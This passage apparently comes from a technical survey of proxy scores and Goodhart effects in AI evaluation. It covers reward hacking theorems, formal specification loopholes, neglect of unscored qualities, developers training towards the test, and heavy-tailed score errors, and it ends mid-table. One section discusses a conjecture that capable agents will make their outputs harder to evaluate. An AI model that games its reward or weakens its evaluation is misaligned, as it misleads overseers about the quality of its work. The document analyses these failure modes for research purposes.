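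*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this proof works only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, a condition the original theorem leaves out. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and a proxy can only rank the two correctly, rank them backwards or tie them, which makes it trivial. The correction is minor, but it matters for very small sets of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of two policies, the one that is optimal for the proxy and a reference policy. The result guarantees that the proxy does not rank those two backwards, but it does not cover any other policy.

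Even on a finite set of policies, a designer cannot freely choose which distinctions to drop. Skalse and colleagues examine an environment with two situations and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. In each of those 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can be tied, one pair at a time, without reversing the order of any other pair. Tying any three policies forces the fourth to tie as well.

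An infinite set of policies can also be safe if it is restricted enough. Suppose that the true reward ranks policy P above Q and Q above R, and the proxy ranks P above both but ties Q with R. If the robot may mix Q and R in any proportion but may never mix either with P, the proxy ties all those mixtures and ranks P above them, so it never reverses the true ranking.

### When a sample is enough

The library tests the summariser on 500 papers, so the score leaves out how it handles any others. If the developer has seen those 500, a good score may show only that the summariser does well on them. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks when a sample can still support an accurate estimate after the developer has had access to it.

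He sets this up as a game. Nature picks a distribution of inputs and a rule that gives the right answers. Lauren, who builds a predictor, and Evelyn, who evaluates it, both receive the same $n$ examples with their answers. Lauren may use them, and anything else she knows, to build any predictor $f$. Evelyn sees only what $f$ answers on the $n$ examples. From this she must estimate its average error over the whole distribution, $s(f;D)$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\hat{s}$ is her estimate, the soundness condition is

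$$\mathbb{E}_{S_n}\Big[\inf_f\big(\hat{s} - s(f;D)\big)\Big] \ge -e(n)$$

The infimum is inside the average over samples, so Lauren can choose the worst possible predictor for each sample after seeing it. Even then, Evelyn's estimate may understate the error by at most $e(n)$ on average. A matching condition, completeness, limits how far she may overstate it. Without this condition, she could always answer 1. A measure of error is evaluable if Evelyn has a method for which $e(n)$ shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

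If inputs seldom repeat, Evelyn cannot succeed, because Lauren could build a predictor that is right only on the sample, and Evelyn could not tell it from one that is right everywhere. Talwar proves that, trivial cases aside, evaluation is possible exactly when the distribution is "amenable", meaning that for any small probability, some finite set of inputs covers all but that much of the distribution. The number of examples Evelyn needs depends on how many inputs account for most of the probability. When a few inputs do, a predictor that has memorised their answers is accurate on nearly everything its users will ask, so memorising is no longer a way of cheating.

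Evelyn splits her sample in two and lists the inputs in the first half. For each example in the second half, she records the predictor's actual error if the input is on the list and the maximum error, 1, if it is not. She then averages these errors. This can require a lot of data. For 1,000 possible questions with one right answer each, Talwar's formula gives about 2.7 million examples to estimate the error to within 0.15 with 98% confidence. If Lauren had not seen the examples, a standard bound would give about 100. Much of the difference arises because Lauren, having seen them, can place her errors on questions that are more common in reality than in the sample.

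In a stronger version of the result, Evelyn estimates from the sample how much a few inputs dominate, so she doesn't need to know this in advance. She then reports an upper bound that holds with high probability, whatever the distribution. When inputs seldom repeat, the bound is still valid but too loose to be useful.

Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot, which many people will ask for the price of a monthly pass. He also cites a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit in which 10,000 distinct words make up nearly 93% of the text, so a moderately long list of words might be enough to evaluate a text-to-speech system. His evidence that over 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fall under 66 tasks is less convincing, because two prompts can share a task and still need different answers. The library's summariser is a hard case for the same reason, because researchers seldom submit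 the same paper twice.

Querying the predictor on new inputs can sometimes help Evelyn even if she has no answers for them. Talwar uses "self-correctors", procedures that query a predictor at several random inputs and combine the answers to repair its occasional mistakes. Evelyn can then test the repaired predictor on her labelled examples and measure how often the original differs from it. Self-correctors work when the right answers follow a known kind of rule, such as whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones, but nobody has such a rule for good summaries.

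Evaluability also concerns only the measured error. If the library's grader ignores the size of a trial, even a sound estimate of the average mark won't reflect it. Talwar sets aside changes in the distribution of inputs and the question of whether a measure captures what its users mean by it.

### Proving that a specification holds

In formal verification, a developer writes a specification of what a program must do, and software then tries to prove that the program meets it. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a specification as a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs. The result is a one-bit score, "proved" or "not proved", but a proof covers every valid input, even if there are infinitely many, and assumes nothing about which inputs are common. *Intent Formalization* (2026) contrasts formal verification with testing, which checks finitely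 many inputs and can miss failures on the rest.

The bit is only as good as the specification. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. Also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input removes this loophole. For a list of whole numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output, so the proof loses no information about whether the program sorts correctly. It still doesn't distinguish a fast program from one that would take a century, which matters if the user values speed.

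Real specifications go wrong less visibly. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI coding agents wrote in a language with a built-in proof system. In an implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with several parameter sets, one routine always encoded two bits per coefficient, which is correct for the smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. The prover accepted a complete proof of the code, and the code passed the published test cases for the smallest set. It took a handful of test cases for the larger sets to expose the mistake.

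The limits that the proof avoided return when we check the specification against what people want. Some researchers turn individual test cases into small theorems about the specification, but this checks only finitely many cases. *AuXSpec* notes that when no proof of such a theorem is found, the case may stay unresolved or go to an AI judge. *claimcheck* has one language model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compare the translation with that requirement. This may well find mistakes, but the second model's verdict is itself a proxy for whether the specification is right.

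The library could specify that every number in a summary must occur in the paper, and a developer might prove that the summariser always meets this requirement. A stricter specification could require each number to describe the same quantity as in the paper, if someone could define "the same quantity" precisely enough for a theorem prover. Nobody has written a postcondition requiring that a summary let researchers judge correctly whether to read the paper.

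## What happens to the qualities a score omits?

Any score that is practical for the library to use will probably omit some quality its readers care about. Omitting a quality does not by itself make it worse. A summariser trained only for clarity might become less accurate, but it might also become more accurate, because it is hard to summarise a paper clearly without understanding it. In the main formal models of this problem, omitted qualities get worse because they compete with the scored ones for limited resources such as effort, money or space.

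### Paying for one task out of two

Economists first studied this competition in human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests covered.

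In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, $t_1$, and into higher-order thinking, $t_2$. This effort costs the teacher $C(t_1,t_2)$ and is worth $B(t_1,t_2)$ to the school. The school can measure only $t_1$, so it pays a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha$ for each measured unit. Teachers are assumed to put some effort into thinking skills without being paid for it. If the measurement is exact, the best rate is

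$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of one more unit of effort on each task, and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the effort the teacher withdraws from thinking skills for each unit added to basic skills. Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth 1. If each extra unit on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking skills, the best rate is 0.5. If the tasks help each other, and each extra unit instead adds half a unit on thinking skills, the best rate is 1.5, which is more than basic skills are worth on their own. Noise in the measurement lowers the best rate in either case, because it makes a risk-averse teacher's pay less certain.

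In another of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder attends to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder ignores detail entirely. The builder can move hours freely between the two, so any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to spend no time on detail. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage. This works because the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for that wage and to divide it as the homeowner asks. A language model has no such willingness unless its earlier training produced something similar.

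Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs. If one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, the employer can pay the first worker by results without drawing effort away from the unmeasured tasks.

### When optimising a partial proxy lowers true value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies the same idea to an AI system, which it calls a robot. The world has $L$ attributes, and its true value is people's utility $U$, which rises with each of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible. More of any attribute uses more of a shared resource, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot pursues a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes until the proxy can go no higher.

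"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that if a robot keeps changing the world to raise a proxy score and settles on a final state, every attribute the score omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise a scored one, and get a higher score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that diversity and well-being start high and that no attribute can fall below 0:

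| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the robot passes through the middle state, utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, while the proxy rises throughout.

A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses. For every utility level $u$, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have utility of at least $u$ must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This can happen when each attribute adds less utility per unit of resource as it grows. If the condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility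 below any level, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is also necessary for this guarantee.

The loss in the recommender example is limited. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but when the limit applies to the attributes' squares, a negative attribute uses resources too. Even if diversity could go below 0, pushing it there would not raise the score.

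*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical study of the model, gives an example that meets the assumption. Utility is the sum of two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, under the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The proxy is $x$ alone. Happiness can never exceed about 4.32, however much beauty the robot gives up. The robot finishes with a utility of about 4.25 if the lowest possible beauty is 0, and about −5.7 if beauty can fall to −10.

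Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies do harm. It is too weak because it can hold even when optimizing the proxy raises utility. In this example, utility rises from 4 to 4.25 if both features start at 2 and neither can fall below 0. The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Rescaling utility to lie between 0 and 1, while keeping all states in the same order, would break the condition without changing what the robot does.

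He proposes two other conditions. "Minimal Balance" holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to a best state. "Actual Balance" holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so it can hold even if there is a limit on how bad things can get.

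The Actual Balance condition is stricter than it needs to be. In the recommender example, a state with no diversity can still reach a utility of 17.3, which is higher than the starting 16, so the condition fails for diversity and, by symmetry, for well-being. But optimizing the proxy drives both to 0, and no state with both at 0 has a utility above 14.1. It would be enough to require that every state with all the omitted features at their minimum is worse than the starting state.

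Conditions of this kind come close to assuming their conclusion, because anyone applying them must already know that no gain elsewhere could make up for the loss. That assumption is often reasonable. For example, a completely inaccurate summary, however clear, is worse than nearly anything the summariser writes now.

The claim that the omitted qualities reach their minimum is harder to defend for the summariser. The proof assumes that the proxy can always rise when more resources become available, but a mark from 1 to 10 cannot. Once a summary scores 10, giving up accuracy cannot raise its mark. The proof also assumes that lowering accuracy frees resources that can be used to raise the mark. Neth adds that the results describe only where optimisation ends, and that predicting how soon the harm begins would require further assumptions about how optimisation proceeds.

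### Changing the proxy along the way

One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to forbid the robot to change any omitted attribute. If the proxy values the scored attributes correctly, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. But the robot would have to protect many attributes that nobody had listed, which they expect to remain hard.

The other remedy is for people to regularly check the results and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because the robot might greatly reduce diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The remedy therefore assumes an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes no more than the gain in the proxy requires.

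The remedy depends on each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility it adds per unit of resource:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\Big/\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$$

If the proxy covers the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities, small enough improvements in the proxy also raise utility. In the recommender, the sensitivity of an attribute with value $s_i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. If the remedies are combined, so that each new proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot leaves the others alone, the process converges on the best possible state.

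Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a weaker policy of pursuing the best available proxy and stopping when things get worse. People then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, though even this can be hard to judge if the harm appears late or has another cause. He also suggests comparing the utility lost by measuring true utility with the utility lost by using the proxy. In the recommender, the proxy ends 5.9 below the best state, so measuring and pursuing true utility would be worthwhile if doing so lost less than 5.9.

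### How much effort an omitted quality gets

Wang and Huang claim a more general result, that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation does not cover. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has $N \ge 2$ dimensions.
2. The evaluation reports only $K < N$ dimensions.
3. The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a finite budget of effort.
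5. When an agent has several tools, the number of qualities grows with the number of pairs of tools.

The main theorem uses the first four. True value is a weighted sum of the qualities, with a positive weight $w_i$ on each. Effort $e_i$ on a quality produces $g_i(e_i)$ of it, with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximising $\sum_i \tilde w_i\, g_i(e_i)$ within its budget, where $\tilde w_i$ is the effective weight of each quality. This weight is $(1-\lambda)w_i$ for an omitted quality and $(1-\lambda)w_i + \lambda r_i$ for a scored one, where $r_i$ is the weight that the evaluation puts on it.

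The "alignment gap" $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, rather than a true objective the agent has internalised. Wang and Huang suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

Suppose a summary has two equally valuable qualities, clarity and accuracy, and the grader scores only clarity, with a weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort available is 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the effective weights are 1 for clarity and 0.2 for accuracy. The best split of effort is proportional to the squares of these weights, or 1 to 0.04.

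| Alignment gap $\lambda$ | Effort on clarity | Effort on accuracy | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideal) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.41 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.18 | 17% |

The general proof compares each quality's effective weight with its true weight. The ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ is $1-\lambda$ for omitted qualities and higher for scored ones. If an omitted quality got at least its ideal share of effort, every scored quality would get more than its ideal share, because its ratio is higher, and the total would exceed the budget. The omitted quality must therefore get less than its ideal share.

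The strict version of this result holds only if the first bit of effort on every quality is extremely productive, as it is when quality is the square root of effort. Otherwise, the ideal allocation may give the omitted quality no effort. Suppose clarity is worth ten times as much as accuracy, and each quality equals $\log(1+e)$, where $e$ is the effort spent on it. The ideal allocation then puts all the effort into clarity. An agent scored only on clarity does the same, so leaving accuracy out of the score loses nothing. Wang and Huang allow for qualities that get no effort but still claim that the agent's allocation always differs from the ideal, which this example contradicts.

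The loss is also measured against the ideal use of the budget, not the agent's earlier performance. With $\lambda = 0.8$, true value is about 1.18 times the square root of the budget, so an agent with a budget of 1.45 produces more true value than an ideal agent with a budget of 1. A summariser could become more capable, neglect accuracy badly and still write better summaries than before. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, true value can fall below its starting level. Evaluation also cannot help in Wang and Huang's model, because an agent that ignored it entirely ($\lambda = 0$) would be ideal. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, however, teachers may work harder overall when the school pays them by results.

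### Scores that include every quality

Wang and Huang's proof assumes that the score ignores some qualities, but their second axiom does not require this. A grader's score equal to clarity plus accuracy has one dimension, so it satisfies the axiom. Both effective weights are then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1$, and the agent splits its effort equally, as it should. As with the order-preserving scores in the previous section, losing information about the separate qualities does no harm if the total is right.

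The paper discusses a similar objection, that one evaluator could judge everything an agent does. It replies that a single score guides the agent only in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and leaves all other directions uncontrolled. But if true value is a weighted sum of qualities and the score uses the correct weights, moving at right angles to that direction does not change true value. The reply applies to a single score with the wrong weights, and getting hundreds of weights right may be very hard. The theorem therefore shows that omitting qualities distorts effort, but it does not show that every finite evaluation must distort effort.

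The result also weakens when one kind of effort improves several qualities. Suppose careful reading improves clarity and accuracy equally, while polishing prose improves only clarity. The library would want 80% of the effort to go into reading. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and only clarity scored, the agent puts 59% into reading and loses less than 3% of the attainable value, compared with 17% when the qualities had separate efforts. Wang and Huang acknowledge that shared effort reduces the distortion, but say that some remains unless the overlap is perfect. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, rewarding the measured task can even increase effort on the unmeasured one.

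### Predicting which qualities will suffer

Wang and Huang propose calculating the ratio $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$, which they call the "distortion index", before deployment to predict which qualities an agent will neglect or overdo. For example, if raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing falsehood, the reward model will give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the index will predict flattery.

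The split of a fixed budget depends on how the indices compare with one another, so they are wrong to claim that a scored quality with an index below 1 gets less effort than it should. If the grader's weight on clarity falls from 1 to 0.5, clarity's index is 0.6 and accuracy's is 0.2, so clarity gets 90% of the effort instead of half, even though its index is below 1. With square-root production, each quality's effort relative to its ideal is proportional to $D_i^2$. The index can therefore rank qualities by how much they lose, but a value of 1 has no special meaning.

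Calculating each quality's index requires a list of the qualities, their true weights, the reward model's implicit weights, and $\lambda$. Developers can estimate the implicit weights by changing each quality slightly and measuring how the reward model's score responds. The true weights have to come from experts or users. A quality that nobody listed gets no index, though it may well be among the neglected ones.

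*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a "distortion index" based on this work but calculates a different quantity. It tests the reward model on pairs of outputs that differ in a known quality, measures how strongly the scores separate them, and compares this separation with that for the best-covered quality. A high value means poor coverage, whereas neglected qualities have low values in Wang and Huang's index. The library's formula also omits the true weights, so it can show that a reward model barely responds to accuracy, but not that it responds too strongly to length.

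### More tools and lower coverage

Many AI agents use tools such as search engines, calculators and databases. By Wang and Huang's fifth axiom, $T$ tools bring at least

$$N(T) = T + a\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

qualities, where $a$ is the fraction of pairs that interact. Each tool adds the question of whether the agent used it correctly, and each interacting pair adds the question of whether the agent combined the two correctly. Connecting one more tool takes roughly constant work, but checking it against all the existing tools takes more work each time. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the fraction of qualities scored approaches zero.

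If each tool has one scored quality and a fifth of the pairs of tools each add an unscored one, an evaluation covers 10 of 19 qualities at 10 tools and 100 of 1,090 at 100 tools. Wang and Huang cite their main theorem to conclude that distortion must also grow as tools are added. But that theorem compares an agent with the ideal at a single level of coverage, so it doesn't establish how distortion changes as coverage falls.

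The step can fail in Wang and Huang's own model. The losses below are for qualities of equal worth, square-root production, a budget of 1 and a weight of 1 on each scored quality. The last column describes an agent that responds only to the score, a case they exclude.

| Tools | Qualities | Share scored | Loss of true value, $\lambda = 0.8$ | Loss of true value, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
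| 10 | 19 | 53% | 16% | 27% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 24% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 7% | 90% |

At $\lambda = 0.8$, the percentage loss rises and then falls. It falls because, with 1,000 tools, there are so many omitted qualities that the agent gives them 80% of its effort in total, despite the low weight of each, and divides that effort evenly among them, as the ideal agent would. The absolute loss keeps growing towards a limit of about 25, while the ideal value grows without limit. If the agent cares only about its score, the omitted qualities get no effort, and lower coverage means a greater loss. The danger of adding tools therefore depends heavily on how much of the true objective the agent has internalised.

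### Agents that weaken their own evaluation

So far the evaluation has stayed fixed while the agent responds to it, a situation Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime. They conjecture that an agent that is capable enough will enter a "Campbell regime", named after Donald Campbell, in which it puts some of its effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate. The agent puts all its effort into the work itself until its capability passes a threshold, beyond which further work brings such small returns that it gains more by weakening the evaluation. They also conjecture that just above the threshold, a more capable agent may produce worse results for the people it works for.

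Wang and Huang present both claims as conjectures and acknowledge that their argument for the threshold is incomplete. The threshold also depends on a benefit that is not in their main model, an additional gain from manipulation that they assume grows with capability. In the main model, each scored quality adds to what the agent maximises, so an agent that reduced the number of scored qualities would only lower its own total.

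### Developers who train towards the test

An evaluation can also omit whole tasks. *Strategic Evaluation*, a Stanford and Harvard study by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator who wants AI models to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. A developer then trains the model it expects to score best, and the evaluator tests it. The study defines performance on a task as true accuracy over all possible questions of that kind, so the problem of omitted tasks remains even if no test question leaks.

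If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on any others. The paper proves that for any such set, there is an additional task and a weighting of all the tasks under which the developer's chosen model is worse than the best available one. The proof constructs a very valuable task that a different model does better. Publishing the tasks therefore risks a loss, but the loss may be small or zero if the unpublished tasks need the same skills as the published ones.

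The proposed remedy is to test one task drawn at random from a private set. The developer then trains for every task it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator doesn't know about. If the developer's beliefs about the test match the tasks' real importance, its best choice is also the best for society. The scheme works partly because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. It doesn't help with tasks that neither of them has thought of.

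When beliefs and importance differ, the paper bounds the loss by

$$4M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi)$$

$M$ is the largest gap between any two models' scores on one task, and TV is the total variation distance between the tasks' real importance $\mu$ and the developer's beliefs $\tilde\pi$. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The loss can never exceed $M$ anyway, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/4.

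A score based on one task is very noisy, but testing more tasks reveals more about the private set. If the evaluator tests $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds, from a universe of $n$ tasks, the bound becomes $4M\,kt/(kt+n)$, assuming that the developer knows all the tasks and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance. For 400 tasks, the bound stops being informative after 33 rounds at 4 tasks a round, or after 4 rounds at 32 tasks a round. The evaluator can offset this leakage by finding gaps in its coverage, for example from users' reports of failures, and adding tasks to fill them. This may be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

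The paper also reports a simulation based on the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers summarised the 13,542 questions as combinations of eight skills, then created a pool of 400 tasks. Four of the skills were hidden from the evaluator, who knew only the 90 tasks that needed none of those four. With random testing, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. With published tasks, the developer's model stayed well short of that result. Over 200 rounds of testing, the loss grew steadily if the evaluator never filled the gaps, and rose then fell if the evaluator did.

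The simulated models had a fixed total capacity, so improving one skill always made another worse. The simulation shows how developers would respond to that trade-off, but it does not test whether training a real language model on some tasks makes it worse at the rest.

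## What happens when a score is roughly right but wrong in places?

A grader can take every quality into account and still misjudge some summaries, most by a little and a few by a lot. If all the errors are small, maximising the grader's score does little harm. If some are large, the outcome depends on how often a search finds the summaries that the grader misjudges by a lot, and on whether those summaries tend to be bad.

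### When every error is small

Suppose a score $S(y)$ is within $e$ of the true value $V(y)$ on every output. Let $y^*$ be the output with the highest true value and $\hat y$ the output with the highest score. Then

$$\begin{aligned} V(\hat y) &\ge S(\hat y) - e \\ &\ge S(y^*) - e \\ &\ge V(y^*) - 2e \end{aligned}$$

The first and last steps follow from the limit on errors, and the middle step holds because no output scores higher than $\hat y$. If the grader is never wrong by more than half a mark, the top-scoring summary is at most one mark worse than the best one, no matter how many drafts the library compares.

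Similar reasoning shows that any change that raises the score lowers true value by less than $2e$. The bound still holds after averaging, so it also applies to policies that choose at random. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that such a score is usually still hackable over all stochastic policies, but the bound keeps the loss from any single switch to a higher-scoring policy small.

The bound holds only if the error is small on every output, not just on average. If the grader overrates one summary in a million by 9 marks, its average error hardly changes, but a search for the highest score may find that summary.

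*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary outputs, the correlation between score and true value is about 0.88. A single output has an average true value of 0.74. Keeping the highest-scoring of four outputs raises this to 0.84, because the hack rarely appears and the score distinguishes good outputs from fair ones. The highest-scoring of 100 averages only 0.47, because the candidates then usually include the hack, which always gets the highest score.

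Two proxies with the same largest error can do different amounts of harm, depending on how often the model initially produces the wrongly scored outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies, each with a largest error of 0.9, for a model with an initial true reward of 0.31. One overrates outputs that are rare at first, and selecting harder on it raises true reward to about 0.68 before driving it towards 0.10. The other makes its largest error on an output the model already produces often, and true reward falls from the start.

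### Errors that behave like noise

In the regressional case, the score is the true value plus independent noise. Suppose the true value $V$ and the score error $X$ are both standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the library keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts. The score $S = V + X$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$.

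Since $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, each supplies half of any given score on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The winning draft therefore has an expected true value of about 2.3, and its score is too high by the same amount.

| Drafts | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
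| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

More drafts make the winning score more misleading, but they also make the winning summary better. Choosing the highest score remains the best use of the grader. (A trained grader's error on a given summary is fixed, so this model applies only if the errors look random across drafts.)

The overestimate is an example of the optimiser's curse. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is probably too high. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder may be as likely to bid too high as too low, but the winner has probably bid too high.

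The curse is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth \$10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of \$2. The other five are worth −\$20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of \$100. The agent picks one of the bad actions about 90% of the time, because one of their estimates usually comes out far too high.

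A Bayesian correction moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. For the 1,000 drafts, this halves every score, so the forecast becomes correct but the same draft wins. For the ten actions, the correction could change the choice, because the very noisy estimates would count for little. But the agent has to know how noisy each estimate is, and Arbital points out that a wide enough search will also find mistakes in the agent's noise estimates.

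The entry applies the same reasoning to an AI that maximises an imperfect statement of human values. The AI would tend to find outcomes that the statement overrates. According to the entry, though, nobody had convincingly specified exactly when this happens, and selecting on the proxy still works well in the normal case.

### Heavy and light tails

Part of the answer lies in how quickly large errors become rare. Among standard normal errors above 4, fewer than 1% exceed 5. If instead the probability of an error above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, a "power law", about half of the errors above 4 exceed 5. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

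$$e^{ax}\,P(X > x) \to \infty \quad\text{for every } a > 0$$

as $x$ grows, which means that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Other distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study accepting only outputs that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. They assume that the score's error is independent of true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average true value of the accepted outputs eventually returns to the average for all outputs. (The proof uses a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail.) If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted outputs grows without limit.

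The difference comes from how much a higher true value raises an output's chance of passing. If the threshold is 100, an output with a true value of 2 needs an error above 98 to pass, and one with a true value of −2 needs an error above 102. With the power law, the better output is only 13% more likely to pass, since $(102/98)^3 \approx 1.13$. At a threshold of 1,000, it is about 1% more likely. With normal errors, the advantage grows as the threshold rises, and at a threshold of 10 the better output is already more than $10^{17}$ times as likely to pass.

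El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether score and true value remain correlated among the top-scoring outputs. They call the effect "weak" if this correlation falls to zero, making further selection useless, and "strong" if it becomes negative, making further selection harmful. Except in one worst-case result, they too assume that the score's error is independent of true value.

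With normal errors, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly while true value keeps rising. If true value lies between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, true value rises and then levels off. If the errors follow a power law, true value rises and then falls back to the original average.

The fall happens because worse outputs need larger errors to pass the threshold, and when errors follow a power law, those that exceed a higher minimum also exceed it by more on average. With the power law used above and a threshold of 10, outputs that pass have an average score of 15 if their true value is 0 and 14.5 if it is 1, so selecting among them by score favours the worse ones.

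El-Mhamdi and Hoang infer that even a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal may not justify selecting more strictly than roughly the top half. This warning is too general, because it concerns cases where the errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is bounded. In their own example where both goal and error follow power laws, stricter selection does no harm until it reaches about the top one in four million.

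Independence also ensures that selected outputs are at least as good on average as unselected ones, however heavy the tails are. For any given error, a better output gets a higher score, so it is more likely to pass a threshold or win a best-of-$n$ contest. "Catastrophic Goodhart" therefore means here that selection brings no improvement, which can still be bad for a developer who relied on the score to make a model safe.

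### Why staying close to the original model may not help

Developers penalize the policy for moving away from the original model, using the term $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, to keep it among outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the scores of the original model's outputs are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any target average score, however high, and any distance from the original model, however small, some policy reaches the target while staying within that distance.

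To see how, take a policy that copies the original model except that, in a share $10/t$ of cases, it produces an output scoring above $t$. These outputs add at least 10 to the average score, however large $t$ is. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such outputs were originally:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it | KL cost with tail $x^{-3}$ | KL cost with tail $e^{-x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
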